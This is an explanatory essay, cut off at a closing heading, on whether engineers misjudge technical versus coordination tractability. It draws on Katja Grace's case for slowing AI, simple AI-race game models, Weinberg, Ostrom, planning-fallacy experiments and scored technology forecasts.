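# Do engineers systematically misjudge technical versus coordination tractability?

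## The claim and how it can be tested

Engineers and scientists often have to judge whether more work would solve a hard problem. The obstacle may be technical, as in building a working fusion reactor, or it may be coordination, which means getting people, firms or governments to act together or hold back, as with a treaty banning a weapon. Some critics say technical experts overestimate the chance of solving hard engineering problems and underestimate the chance of getting people to agree. If the critics are right, the experts' advice will tend to shift money and talent from negotiation to laboratories, even where negotiation would do more good.

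People who worry about dangerous AI have argued over a version of this claim. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, states it bluntly in the imagined conversation that opens *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). Some people fear that AI might kill everyone, so they try to design a superhuman AI of perfect goodness to prevent it. After a decade and a half they give up. Somebody then asks whether they should try to stop the dangerous AI from being built. They reply that this would mean coordinating a great many people, and that they may be arrogant but they "aren't delusional".

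Grace objects to a double standard. In alignment, the technical work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, people met "mountainous challenges" with "enthusiasm for mountainous efforts". When people discussed slowing AI down, Grace found a "can't do attitude" and a wish to dismiss the idea. Grace adds that if early alignment researchers had treated their own obstacles that way, they would have given up in 2005. Grace supports the argument with some simple game models of an AI race, but only tentatively favors slowing AI down. Grace is firmer that people should hold both kinds of project to the same standard of ambition.

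Grace offers this as an impression of one community, seen through a "one-person window". It also mixes doubts that a slowdown could work with other kinds of objection, and a test has to separate the two. Many of the objections Grace had heard were not about feasibility. Some people feared that careful countries and companies would fall behind reckless ones. Others thought fast progress was safer, did not want to fight with friends who worked on AI, or disliked sounding like Luddites. Someone can hold any of these views without misjudging the odds of agreement. Grace had also heard that convincing AI professors of the danger was practically impossible, and that coordinating the whole world looked wildly difficult. Those are judgements of feasibility, and events can show them to be wrong.

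### Technical problems, coordination problems and tractability

In a technical problem, the main obstacle is that nobody yet knows how to make something work. In a coordination problem, it is getting many people, firms or states to act together or to hold back. Alignment is mostly a technical problem, while international restraint on AI is mostly a coordination problem. International restraint here means that states agree, or act in parallel, to slow, limit or forbid some kind of AI development. This is narrower than what Grace had in mind, which included falling investment and informal norms among researchers.

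Most problems have both a technical and a coordination component. Measles has had a working vaccine for decades, yet according to UNICEF's *Global childhood immunization coverage inches forward despite conflict and hesitancy* (2026), only 84% of children received a first dose in 2025. Preventing outbreaks takes 95% coverage, and 57 countries reported large or disruptive outbreaks that year. The reasons UNICEF gives include conflict, poverty, weak funding and parents' hesitancy, none of which is a gap in knowledge of how to immunise a child. Coverage can also change quickly. In a single year it rose 22 percentage points in Sudan, during a war, and fell 23 points in Bosnia and Herzegovina.

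But a vaccination campaign involves engineering too. The National Library of Medicine's *Preventing Disease* credits the campaign against smallpox to both cooperation and technology. The Soviet Union first proposed a global effort and gave more than 80% of the vaccine, and a freeze-dried vaccine that kept for a month replaced a liquid one that health workers had to use within 48 hours. Whether a problem counts as technical or coordination therefore depends on which obstacle is the main one at the time. An analyst who already knows the outcome can attribute a success to engineering and a delay to politics, so a fair test classifies a problem by how it looked when somebody made the forecast.

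Tractability is how much progress a given amount of extra effort makes toward solving a problem. The EA Forum's *Tractability*, a reference entry for people choosing where to give money or work, defines it in much the same way. Tractability differs from difficulty, since a very hard problem may still respond well to another hundred researchers, and an easier one may already have all the people it can use. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* puts a limit on how much tractability usually varies between problems, with exceptions where the next doubling of effort achieves unusually little. A treaty that achieves nothing until the last major power signs might be one such exception.

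Very few historical forecasts are about tractability in this sense. Forecasters predict whether or when something will happen, given the effort they expect people to make. An expert can be right that a treaty is unlikely because nobody is working on it, and still badly underestimate what a serious attempt would achieve. The forecasting record is therefore only indirect evidence about Grace's complaint.

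### Three versions of the claim

The complaint can mean at least three different things, and evidence for one may count against another.

The claim can be that engineers as a group judge these matters differently from economists, diplomats or historians, and less accurately. To test it, one would ask all of them the same questions and compare their answers with what happens. The claim gains support if engineers give higher chances to inventions and lower chances to agreements than the others do, and the outcomes favour the others. It fails if the groups answer alike, or if the engineers differ and turn out to be right. A difference between groups is not enough to show that one of them is misjudging. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* reports that the median researcher working on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across the board) expected human-level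 AI about two decades sooner than the median AI researcher outside that subfield. Optimists may be more likely to join the subfield, or its members may know more. AI Impacts leans towards the first explanation but grants that the second is hard to rule out.

Asymmetric optimism is the claim that the same experts are too hopeful about technical problems and too pessimistic about coordination problems. It could be true of diplomats as well as engineers. Testing it requires forecasts of both kinds of problem from the same people, along with the outcomes, but no comparison group. Errors in these opposite directions would support the claim. If the experts were too hopeful about both kinds of problem, they would be general optimists and the claim would be wrong. If they overrated technology but judged coordination accurately, that would confirm only half the claim, and would not justify raising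 estimates of what diplomacy can do.

The rival hypothesis is own-field optimism, which holds that experts are too hopeful about whatever they work on, technical or not. Tichy (2002), in *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, examined German and Austrian Delphi surveys, in which experts answer in several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing the group's anonymous ones. The more highly respondents rated their own knowledge of a topic, the more optimistic they were about it, and top-rated experts in business were more optimistic than those in universities or government. This correlation does not show whose forecasts were right. Still, two of Tichy's findings fit poorly with asymmetric optimism. The optimism was stronger for organisational innovations, and Tichy attributes the bias partly to experts underestimating the problems of implementing and spreading an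 innovation, which are largely problems of other people's behaviour.

Asymmetric optimism and own-field optimism predict the same thing for engineers forecasting their own technology, but their predictions can differ for negotiators. People who work on treaties will expect too many treaties if own-field optimism is right, and too few if asymmetric optimism applies to them too. Engineers' forecasts about somebody else's technology also help distinguish the two, because own-field optimism gives no particular reason to expect those forecasts to be too hopeful.

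A good study would therefore ask people about topics both inside and outside their specialities. The psychologist Philip Tetlock did this in a long-running project on political forecasting, asking each expert about two countries within their field and two outside it. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Luke Muehlhauser (2019) rates Tetlock's work as perhaps the nearest thing to a sound test of long-range forecasts. But Tetlock's sample questions are about topics like elections, economic growth and defence spending, so they cannot show how the same experts would have done on engineering.

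### How to score a forecast

The simplest check is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. About 70% of the events a forecaster gives a 70% chance should occur. One forecast can't show much about calibration. If an event given a 10% chance happens, the forecaster may have been wrong, or the estimate may have been right and this was the one time in ten.

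A forecaster also needs a baseline to beat. The usual one is the base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs in a defined group of past cases (the reference class). The choice of reference class can determine the estimate. Someone estimating the chance of a treaty on AI would get very different numbers by counting all the treaties that governments have formally negotiated, only arms agreements between rivals, or every proposal that any scientist ever put to a government.

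The Brier score combines these ideas in one figure. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, defines it as the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. For a forecast of 80%:

- the event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- the event does not happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

A person who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. The errors are squared so that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they really believe.

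Comparing experts' Brier scores on technical and coordination questions doesn't show which kind they judge worse, because the scores also depend on how often the events happen. Suppose one proposed treaty in ten succeeds, while half of all technical milestones arrive on time. Someone who always forecasts the base rate scores 0.09 on the treaties and 0.25 on the milestones. Lower is better, so the treaty forecasts look much better, even though both sets use only the base rate. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores across sets of events with different frequencies. Hoessly reports a simulation in which forecasts that were ten percentage points too high throughout had a median score of 0.064, because the medical outcomes were fairly predictable. Perfect forecasts scored worse, at 0.167, on a set where the true risks ranged evenly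 from 0 to 1.

A second drawback of the Brier score is that squaring removes the direction of the error, which is what the dispute is about. A cruder measure that keeps the direction is the average forecast minus the share of events that happened, which Hoessly calls calibration in the large. Suppose a group gives ten technical milestones an average chance of 60% and three are met. The error is 0.6 − 0.3 = +0.3, which is too hopeful. If the same group gives ten agreements an average chance of 20% and four are reached, the error is 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2, which is too gloomy. Asymmetric optimism predicts a positive error for technical questions and a negative error for coordination questions, provided that every question is worded so that "yes" means success.

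Many technical forecasts give a date but no probability. One can score these with the delay ratio, which is the time something took divided by the time forecast for it. If an engineer in 2006 expected a machine within ten years and it arrived in 2021, the ratio is 1.5. If it has still not arrived at the end of 2026, the ratio is at least 2. Leaving out such unfinished cases would make forecasters look better than they were, because the worst delays would be missing. The ratio works better for technical forecasts than for coordination forecasts, because engineers tend to give a date, whereas a sceptic about a treaty usually says it will never happen, which leaves no forecast time to divide by.

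### Traps in old forecasts

Muehlhauser, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, looked for past forecasts made ten or more years ahead and commissioned a new study of them, but found it hard to learn much from any of this evidence. The forecasts were often vague. One from 1964 reads, "Reliable weather forecasts will be in use between 1972 and 1988." Nobody can score that without deciding how accurate "reliable" is. Other forecasts were exact, but the statistics needed to check them were missing or contradictory. Forecasters seldom gave probabilities, and there was rarely a simple baseline, such as extending the existing trend, to show whether the questions had been easy. Muehlhauser also often found no sign that anyone had planned to check the answers. Without such a plan, forecasters have little reason to try hard.

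Forecasts that depend on funding are also hard to test. An engineer may promise a working machine in twenty years if the government pays for the full programme. If the government pays for only half, the forecast hasn't been tested and can't fairly be counted as a failure. But if the condition is never met, the engineer can never be shown to be wrong. Diplomats can avoid being tested in the same way by predicting agreement "given political will". Forecasts may also differ from what the forecaster believes. *From Nobel Prize to project management*, a paper on why forecasts for public works go wrong, separates honest optimism from strategic misrepresentation, in which planners distort the figures for political reasons. A hopeful date in a funding application may reflect what the applicant thought the funder wanted to hear.

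The philosopher Toby Ord and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky both cite three famous forecasts. Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy, Enrico Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility", and Wilbur Wright thought powered flight was decades away shortly before he achieved it. All three were technical experts who were too pessimistic about technology, the opposite of what Grace's critics of engineering optimism would expect. But *Failures in technology forecasting*, a reply to Ord and Yudkowsky, finds the cases less clear than they look. When asked, Fermi said that by "remote possibility" he meant 10%. Wright's forecast is known only from his own later account. The reply's strongest point is that people looking for expert blunders would find a few whether experts were right 99% of the time or 1% of the time.

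The same goes for fusion's delays and the ozone treaty's success, which people cite because of how they turned out. Choosing those two cases determines the result of the comparison, unless one corrects for how they were picked. Published predictions are also a selected sample. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* imagines ten authors writing books about the year 2050, each expecting human-level AI in a different decade. Only those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, so someone who later collects predictions will find only the early dates.

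Rutherford's dismissal of atomic energy provoked the physicist Leo Szilard into working out how a chain reaction could release it. This was a self-defeating forecast, a prediction that prompts people to make it false. Warnings about weapons can work the same way. If an expert predicts that dozens of states will build a nuclear bomb, and alarmed governments then agree on limits, the scorer will record the expert as too pessimistic about coordination, even though the warning helped bring about the agreement.

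## Why experts might misjudge the two kinds of problem differently

The attitude that Grace criticises is much older than the worry about AI, and at least one prominent engineer recommended it openly. Alvin Weinberg directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government nuclear research centre. In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966), he argued that social problems are harder than technical ones for two reasons. Their goals are vague, since nobody can say exactly when a city is healthy enough or its air clean enough. They also arise from the behaviour of many people, so solving them means changing many minds. He thought engineering took far fewer decisions, and wrote that once President Roosevelt had decided to pursue atomic energy, it was fairly simple to mobilise the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

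Weinberg proposed the technological fix, an invention that gets round a social problem without requiring people to change their attitudes. For example, an intra-uterine device requires a woman to decide only once, whereas the pill requires her to stay motivated every day. Similarly, engineers can design cars that protect people in a crash even if they continue to drive drunk. Weinberg wrote that the technologist is "appalled by the difficulties faced by the social engineer", while the feasibility of rockets and reactors is "relatively easy to assess". Together these remarks come close to asymmetric optimism, except that Weinberg thought both were correct.

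Weinberg also made a forecast precise enough to score. Southern California and other dry regions were short of water, and persuading people to use less would be slow and uncertain. He wanted to desalt sea water with nuclear reactors instead, and had "little doubt" that huge plants producing both power and fresh water would appear on many dry coasts within ten to twenty years. Sixty years later, they have not appeared. The Soviet Union ran one such plant on the Caspian Sea from 1973, and the Gulf states built many large desalting plants, but theirs burned oil and gas. Even against the twenty-year limit, the delay ratio is at least 3.

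That miss fits optimism about one's own field just as well, because Weinberg's laboratory was developing the technology. Weinberg was also asking the government to put its laboratories to work on social problems, which was a reason to sound confident. The pessimistic half of the claim cannot be tested against the essay, because Weinberg gave no date or probability for any change in public behaviour. The essay is also more modest than its reputation. Weinberg granted that fixes tend to replace one social problem with another, that they mostly buy time, and that technology "will never replace social engineering". Johnston (2018), in *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All*, reads Weinberg's question as a bolder hint that engineers might eventually supplant social scientists and perhaps even lawmakers. Weinberg was careful about the idea with social scientists and more hopeful with engineering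 graduates, so it is hard to tell what Weinberg really expected.

Weinberg argues that saving water is hard because millions of households have to change. The same argument implies, though Weinberg did not say so, that an agreement between states can be easier, because it can need far fewer parties. Three governments negotiated the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. Each had opponents at home to win over, but the task was closer to launching the Manhattan Project than to changing a nation's habits in the number of decisions it required. Someone who thinks of all coordination as mass persuasion will be too pessimistic about small negotiations, which is one way asymmetric optimism could arise.

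Two years before Weinberg's essay, Wiesner and York (1964) took a very different view in *National Security and the Nuclear Test Ban*. They argued that the United States and the Soviet Union were each gaining military power while losing security, and that this dilemma "has no technical solution". Both scientists had long experience of weapons. Jerome Wiesner had been President Kennedy's science adviser, and Herbert York had been the Pentagon's chief scientist.

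Their case rested on the share of attackers a defence had to stop. In the Battle of Britain, the defenders won by shooting down about 10% of the attacking aircraft. At that rate, a bomber delivered only about ten loads of explosive before it was lost, which was too few to be decisive. An attacker with nuclear missiles could launch ten at every important target, and one hit on each would be enough. A defence that stopped 90% of the missiles would therefore fail. Defenders also had to start late, because they could not design a system until they knew what it had to stop. When American engineers developed Nike-Zeus to shoot down incoming warheads, missile designers responded with decoys and with rockets that carried several warheads, and the Pentagon abandoned the system.

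Wiesner and York were nevertheless "optimistic" that the dilemma had a solution, and hoped that the test ban was a first step towards it. Their hope for an agreement, despite their doubts about a technology, shows that not all technical experts shared Weinberg's outlook. They are only two people, though, and Wiesner had served the president who signed the treaty. Their pessimism about defence also partly reflected confidence in engineering, since they expected missile designers to find a way through whatever the defenders built. When engineers are working against other engineers, predicting that one side will fail implies that the other will succeed, so it makes little sense to count the prediction as pessimism about technology in general.

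### Engineers who expected too much of society

Experts can also be too confident about social problems. In *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977), the economist Richard Nelson asked why a country that could land people on the moon could not solve the problems of its inner cities. Some technologists had never expected those problems to be easy. In 1969 the civil rights leader Ralph Abernathy and a group of poor families told NASA's head, Thomas Paine, that the money for the moon launch would be better spent on food. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *While NASA Was Landing on the Moon*, Paine replied that poverty made the Apollo programme "look like child's play".

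Other engineers expected their methods to carry over. In the 1960s, staff from aerospace companies including Lockheed and Aerojet-General applied systems analysis, a way of planning large projects as a set of connected parts, to social problems. Another example is India's village wells. By 1975 the country had about 150,000 new hand pumps, and as many as two thirds were out of order at once. Engineers corrected the faults they found, but the pumps kept breaking. Progress came only when the people in charge planned maintenance and administration together with the design. The engineers had overlooked the coordination problem rather than judged it hopeless.

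In *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How*, Nelson (2002) argues that physical technologies, such as drugs and machines and the instructions for using them, improve faster than social technologies because people can test them precisely and copy what works. Social technologies are ways of dividing up work and coordinating the people who do it. Doctors learned that lime juice prevents scurvy long before anyone knew about vitamins, because lime juice is a well-defined substance and most patients can follow an instruction to swallow it. A teaching method is much harder to specify. Two teachers who believe they are following it may do different things, and its effect depends on the pupil and the rest of the class, so success in one school is weak evidence that it will work in another.

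*The Moon and the Ghetto revisited* (Nelson, 2011) still found great progress against disease but little in how schools educate children. Nelson and the policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz had already proposed three rules for deciding where technological fixes will work (ASU News, *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*, 2008). One rule is that the technology itself should account for most of the link between cause and effect. Hill's *Three rules for technological fixes* recounts their comparison of childhood vaccination with teaching children to read. A vaccine works much the same way in any competent clinic, whereas the results of a reading scheme depend heavily on who uses it.

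Engineers may have trouble seeing this difference. In *On wicked problems and public policy*, the economist Arnold Kling quotes the planners Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber's 1973 observation that scientists and engineers have mostly worked on "tame" problems, where the aim is clear and so is whether anyone has achieved it. Nearly all public policy questions lack both features, which makes them "wicked". Someone who has spent a career on tame problems may expect the same quick feedback from a wicked one, and so expect too much.

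If so, engineers will be too optimistic about coordination as well, and asymmetric optimism does not describe them. Nelson's argument also allows that engineers who are pessimistic about social problems may be right. But it applies better to schools, which need better teaching methods that millions of teachers can use every day, than to treaty negotiations, where governments already know how to write a treaty but often lack a reason to sign. The argument is stronger once a treaty exists, because inspectors then have to check compliance year after year.

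### How danger changes a race

Whether governments have a reason to sign an agreement depends partly on what each could gain by breaking it. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, distinguishes two situations that look alike from outside. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by defecting (building a weapon, for example) whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither defected. In an assurance game, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and defects only because it expects the other to.

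Grace uses a small model to examine which of the two a race to build AI resembles. Two players each decide whether to build, and building uses up one unit. A player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. If either player builds, there may also be a chance that the result destroys everything. In that case, neither player takes anything and each loses ten units. The table gives one player's average payoff at three levels of danger.

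| What the players do | No danger | 50% danger | Certain destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| This player builds alone | +9 | −1 | −11 |
| Only the other player builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 | −6 | −11 |

With no danger, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Building is better whatever the other player does, giving 9 rather than 0 if the other holds back and −1 rather than −10 if the other builds. With certain destruction, holding back is always better. At 50% danger, each payoff is halfway between its values in the other two columns, so building alone gives (9 − 11)/2 = −1. This makes it an assurance game, in which a player does better to hold back if the other does (0 rather than −1) but to build if the other builds (−6 rather than −10).

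Under the same rules, building alone has an average payoff of 9 − 20p, where p is the chance of destruction. This falls below zero once p passes 45%. Joining a player who is building has an average payoff of −1 − 10p, compared with −10 for holding back, so it is worthwhile until p reaches 90%. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma below 45% and an assurance game from there to 90%. Above 90%, neither player has any reason to build.

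Grace says these payoffs are made up, and the result depends heavily on them. A modest risk of a very large loss can make restraint attractive. If destruction means losing 100 units instead of 10, the payoff from building alone is 9 − 110p, and the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma at a danger of only about 8%.

Even then the players may fail to agree, because each must trust the other. In the original game at 50% danger, a player does better by holding back only if they are more than 80% sure that the other will too. The required confidence falls to 50% when the danger is 60%, and to 20% when the danger is 75%. Inspections can help by raising confidence. Evidence of the danger can also help, but only if it persuades both sides. A player who puts the danger at 20% will build regardless, so a rival who puts it at 50% and knows this should build as well.

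Grace also tried a more detailed model, in which each side divides its effort between speed and safety and some of its safety work helps the rival. In one version, AI built without adequate safety work has a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival puts everything into speed, and a player who works only on safety has no chance of finishing first. The player still does best by working only on safety, because half of that work carries over to the rival, and a rival's victory with some safety is better than the player's own victory with none. Most people would instead expect racing to be the right response. Grace thinks these models are probably not very good and that the answer changes with the assumptions, but they still give a reason not to assume that racing is necessary.

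An expert who treats every race as a prisoner's dilemma will be too pessimistic about agreement when the danger is large and both sides recognise it. Grace thinks people worried about AI usually see coordination this way, and suspects they also tend to treat any force that isn't zero as overwhelming, for example by counting a pause that cannot last for ever as no pause at all. Grace replies that the pressure to develop a useful technology is often weak. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year in 1930. Even without a prior agreement, many countries have also held back from cloning humans and altering human genes.

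An observer could also make the opposite mistake and expect too much from talks. Someone who thinks the danger is obvious may see an assurance game where governments, which think the danger is much smaller, see a prize to be won. Game theory does not by itself justify optimism or pessimism about coordination, and it is not evidence about which mistake engineers make.

### Shared pastures and rival states

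There is some evidence that clever people have been too quick to predict failure. The ecologist Garrett Hardin opened *The tragedy of the commons* (1968) by quoting Wiesner and York on a problem with no technical solution, then argued that population growth had none either. His example is a pasture open to all. Each herder gains the full value of an extra animal, while everyone shares the damage from overgrazing, so each keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined. This is a prisoner's dilemma with many players. Hardin concluded that people would have to accept coercion or divide the commons into private property.

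The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied what such groups had done in practice. *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes several that had kept a shared resource going for generations. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 let no household send more cows to the summer pasture than it could feed through the winter. At Alanya in Turkey, fishers drew lots for places along the coast and moved along by one place a day, so everyone got a turn at the best spots. Farmers in Spain and the Philippines ran irrigation systems in similar ways. In the arrangements that lasted, it was clear who belonged, the members made the rules and watched one another, and penalties began small and rose for repeated offences.

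Ostrom also described groups that failed, including other Turkish fisheries. She picked many of the successful cases because they had survived for a long time, so they prove that ruin is not inevitable but can't be used to estimate how often cooperation succeeds.

States that distrust each other lack many of these advantages. A government may be able to hide a laboratory from its rivals more easily than a villager can hide cows from the neighbours. Great powers also have no equivalent of the court that villagers can often turn to when they cannot settle a dispute. Small penalties that grow with each offence are useless if the first offence is decisive, as it is in Grace's model. *Revisiting the Commons* (1999), which Ostrom co-wrote, warned that global problems involve more people, greater cultural differences and faster change than local ones, that a treaty binds only the states that consent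 to it, and that there is only one planet on which to experiment. Ostrom's villages are therefore good evidence against the claim that people never cooperate, but they are a poor guide to how likely particular rivals are to do so.

### Experiments on optimism

The psychological evidence is strongest for technical work, or at least for work that people do themselves. The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own tasks will take, even when similar tasks have overrun before. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their theses. The students expected to take 34 days on average but took 55, about 1.6 times as long, and only about 30% finished by the date they had given. Even when they estimated how long the work would take if everything went as badly as it could, their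 average was only 49 days.

Further experiments by Buehler and colleagues suggest why. When people thought aloud about a deadline, they mostly described how the work would go and said little about how earlier work had gone. They blamed past delays on one-off bad luck. The bias disappeared when the experimenters told people to connect their past experience with their prediction. When people predicted somebody else's progress, they made more use of past experience and expected the work to take longer than it did.

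That last result is an argument that people are too optimistic about their own field, which in engineers would look much like asymmetric optimism. Engineers plan machines but watch treaty negotiations from the outside, so they should be too hopeful about machines and, if anything, too pessimistic about treaties. By the same reasoning, diplomats should be too hopeful about their own treaties and too pessimistic about other people's machines. The planning fallacy also concerns how long a task takes once people have set out to do it, rather than whether it can be done, and a student who misses a deadline can still be right that the thesis is feasible.

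Jørgensen and Faugli put the average cost overrun of software projects at about 30% in *Prediction of Overoptimistic Predictions*. That is much smaller than the students' delay, but the comparison is loose because costs can also rise when a customer asks for something new. They wanted to know whether a personality test could identify engineers who would give realistic estimates, and first tested 25 software engineering students. Fifteen scored as "very pessimistic", yet the group overestimated its own results. At the start of term, 16 expected an A or a B in an examination, but only nine got one. The most pessimistic student predicted an A and received a D.

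The students became more cautious as the result approached. Just before the examination, ten expected an A or a B. Just after it, only five did, fewer than actually earned one. Jørgensen and Faugli suggest that early optimism may encourage people to work harder, while late pessimism protects them from disappointment. The students may also have learned more about how they were doing. If the pattern holds elsewhere, optimism will be greatest in long-range forecasts, where the forecaster has little information and nobody will check the answer soon.

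In another experiment, Jørgensen and Faugli asked 14 senior project managers to estimate the work in a real software project from its specification. Other people were about to carry out the project. The managers' estimates had almost no relation to their scores on a test of general optimism (correlation −0.17, which could easily be chance). The estimates were plotted on a scale from 1,500 to 7,500 hours, and early signs suggested the work would take between 1,700 and 2,200. The managers who gave high figures had probably been too pessimistic. This fits what Buehler and colleagues found about people judging work that is not their own, but the evidence comes from a single project that had not yet finished.

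Jørgensen, Faugli and Gruschke ran two more experiments for *Characteristics of Software Engineers with Optimistic Predictions*, including one in which 20 professionals estimated and then completed five programming tasks. Across the studies, the engineers who made the most optimistic estimates tended to be less skilled, more confident in their accuracy and worse at recalling how long earlier tasks had taken, though much of the variation looked random. Jørgensen had earlier found that engineers with more relevant experience were somewhat less optimistic, which seems to conflict with Tichy's finding that self-rated top experts were more optimistic than their colleagues. One possible explanation is that programmers find out within days whether an estimate was right, while people who forecast the next thirty years of technology may never find out.

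People also tend to think that what they want is likely to happen. In *Desirability bias in foresight*, Ecken, Gnatzy and von der Gracht (2011) compared the probabilities that participants in six Delphi studies gave to desirable, neutral and undesirable developments. Participants systematically rated desirable developments as more probable than neutral ones, and undesirable developments as less probable. The bias shrank over successive rounds but did not always disappear. It could persist if participants shared the same hopes, because seeing the group's answers cannot correct a bias that everyone has.

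Desirability bias, the tendency to overrate the chance of what one wants, applies to treaties as much as to inventions, so an engineer who would welcome both should be too hopeful about both. It makes people more optimistic about the invention than the agreement only if they want the invention and dislike the agreement. Grace describes motives that would have this effect. Some people hope that advanced AI will come soon enough to extend their own lives. Others find designing minds absorbing, or feel uncomfortable about obstructing someone else's project. The bias would tend to make such people underrate the chance of a slowdown, and should make supporters of a slowdown overrate it.

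### What each explanation predicts

The explanations disagree most about coordination problems, and that is also where the tests are missing.

| Explanation | Technical problems | Coordination problems | Evidence from engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking of all coordination as mass persuasion | No prediction | Too gloomy about agreements with few parties | Weinberg's essay |
| Thinking of every race as a prisoner's dilemma | No prediction | Too gloomy when both sides see a large danger | Grace's impressions of people worried about AI |
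| Expecting social problems to behave like engineering ones | No prediction | Too hopeful | Individual cases, such as the Indian pumps |
| Planning fallacy | Too hopeful about one's own projects | Too hopeful about one's own negotiations, too gloomy about other people's | Experiments on software estimates, none on agreements |
| Desirability bias | Too hopeful about inventions one wants | Too hopeful about agreements one wants | Delphi panels, not engineers in particular |

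None of the explanations in the table would make everyone both too optimistic about technology and too pessimistic about agreement. For engineers, the planning fallacy comes closest, but only because they relate differently to the two kinds of work. Otherwise, the pattern requires two causes at once, as when an engineer prone to the planning fallacy also sees every race as a prisoner's dilemma. That combination is plausible, but the experiments don't show how common it is, because neither the thesis writers nor the software engineers had to forecast an agreement.

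## Large sets of technology forecasts compared with what happened

The people in those experiments were mostly predicting work that would take days, weeks or months. Forecasts about whole technologies can cover decades, and several researchers have counted how many forecasts in old collections came true. Few of these forecasts are about agreements, so they test only the technical half of asymmetric optimism.

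### Lists of innovations due by a certain year

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) checked the list with the help of eight experts from industry and universities.

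Each expert rated every forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one so wrong that the expert wondered what the forecasters had been thinking. A 3 meant that the innovation had not arrived but still might. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 of the 100 were. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were accurate, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. Albright argues that computing was easier to forecast because computers were already becoming steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend.

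The judges gave high marks to the forecasts that businesses would use computers everywhere and that satellites would broadcast directly to homes. They gave some of the lowest marks to human hibernation and to a cheap, reasonably effective ground-based defence against ballistic missiles, an idea Wiesner and York had argued against three years earlier. They also gave very low marks to a forecast about using nuclear explosives for digging, mining and generating power. An American test that left a crater nearly 400 metres wide in 1962 showed that the explosives worked, at least for digging. Fallout, public opposition and the 1963 test ban treaty hindered their use, so a list of technical forecasts can include some that failed largely for political reasons.

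Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the forecasts. They also listed 25 innovations they called less likely, and they would still have bet on some of those at five to one, which implies a chance of 83%. They must have thought the 100 main forecasts likelier than that. If they gave the main forecasts an average chance of 85%, their error in calibration in the large was 0.85 − 0.45 = +0.40. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, considers whether they meant something weaker, such as that most items had a fairly good chance, but concludes that they were hugely overconfident.

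That is probably the clearest case of technical over-optimism in any of these collections. But it reflects the views of only two people, and Kahn was best known as a nuclear strategist. Nobody asked a wider group the same 100 questions in 1967, so there is no way to know whether engineers in general were as optimistic.

Forecasters of military technology did much better. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) examines 81 statements about the weapons and equipment expected around 2020. They came from five sources from the 1990s, including a US Army project, a magazine article and a novel by an intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the statements they felt competent to judge from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). A system counted as available if anyone in a technologically developed country had built and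 successfully tested it, offered it for sale or put it into use, even as an experiment.

The average score was 0.76. The 38 statements about sensing, electronic warfare and command averaged 0.87, while the 43 about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. Weapons aimed at visible targets, a category that included lasers and electromagnetic guns, scored 0.50. Albright found a similar advantage for information technology in forecasts made thirty years earlier.

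Kott and Perconti did not require any army to have adopted a system, because they wanted to separate technical progress from politics. Their study therefore tests purely technical forecasts better than Albright's does. But their scoring is lenient, since a system that arrived fifteen years early scores the same as one that arrived on time, and a working prototype scores the same as a weapon every army has. They also removed the forecasters' caveats, so "possible, if research goes well" became a plain prediction that the system would exist. Without the original levels of confidence, we can't tell from the 0.76 figure whether the forecasters were too hopeful. If the forecasters had privately given each statement a 60% chance, for example, they would have been too cautious.

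A list of forecasts that almost all predict something will happen is also biased as a test of optimism. Each failed forecast counts as too much optimism, but technologies that nobody foresaw are missing from the list, so they can't count as too little. Kott and Perconti consider this a more serious limitation than the forecasts' vague wording.

Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, checked 40 of the predicted breakthroughs that the magazine *MIT Technology Review* regularly publishes, and also looked for successful technologies that it had not chosen. Only four of the 40 had sales above $10 billion. Eight technologies that the magazine had not chosen had also passed $10 billion, and three of those had passed $100 billion. The editors were too optimistic about their choices and missed larger successes. However, reaching $10 billion in sales is much harder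 than building a working prototype, and it depends on customers as well as engineers.

### Forecasts with dates

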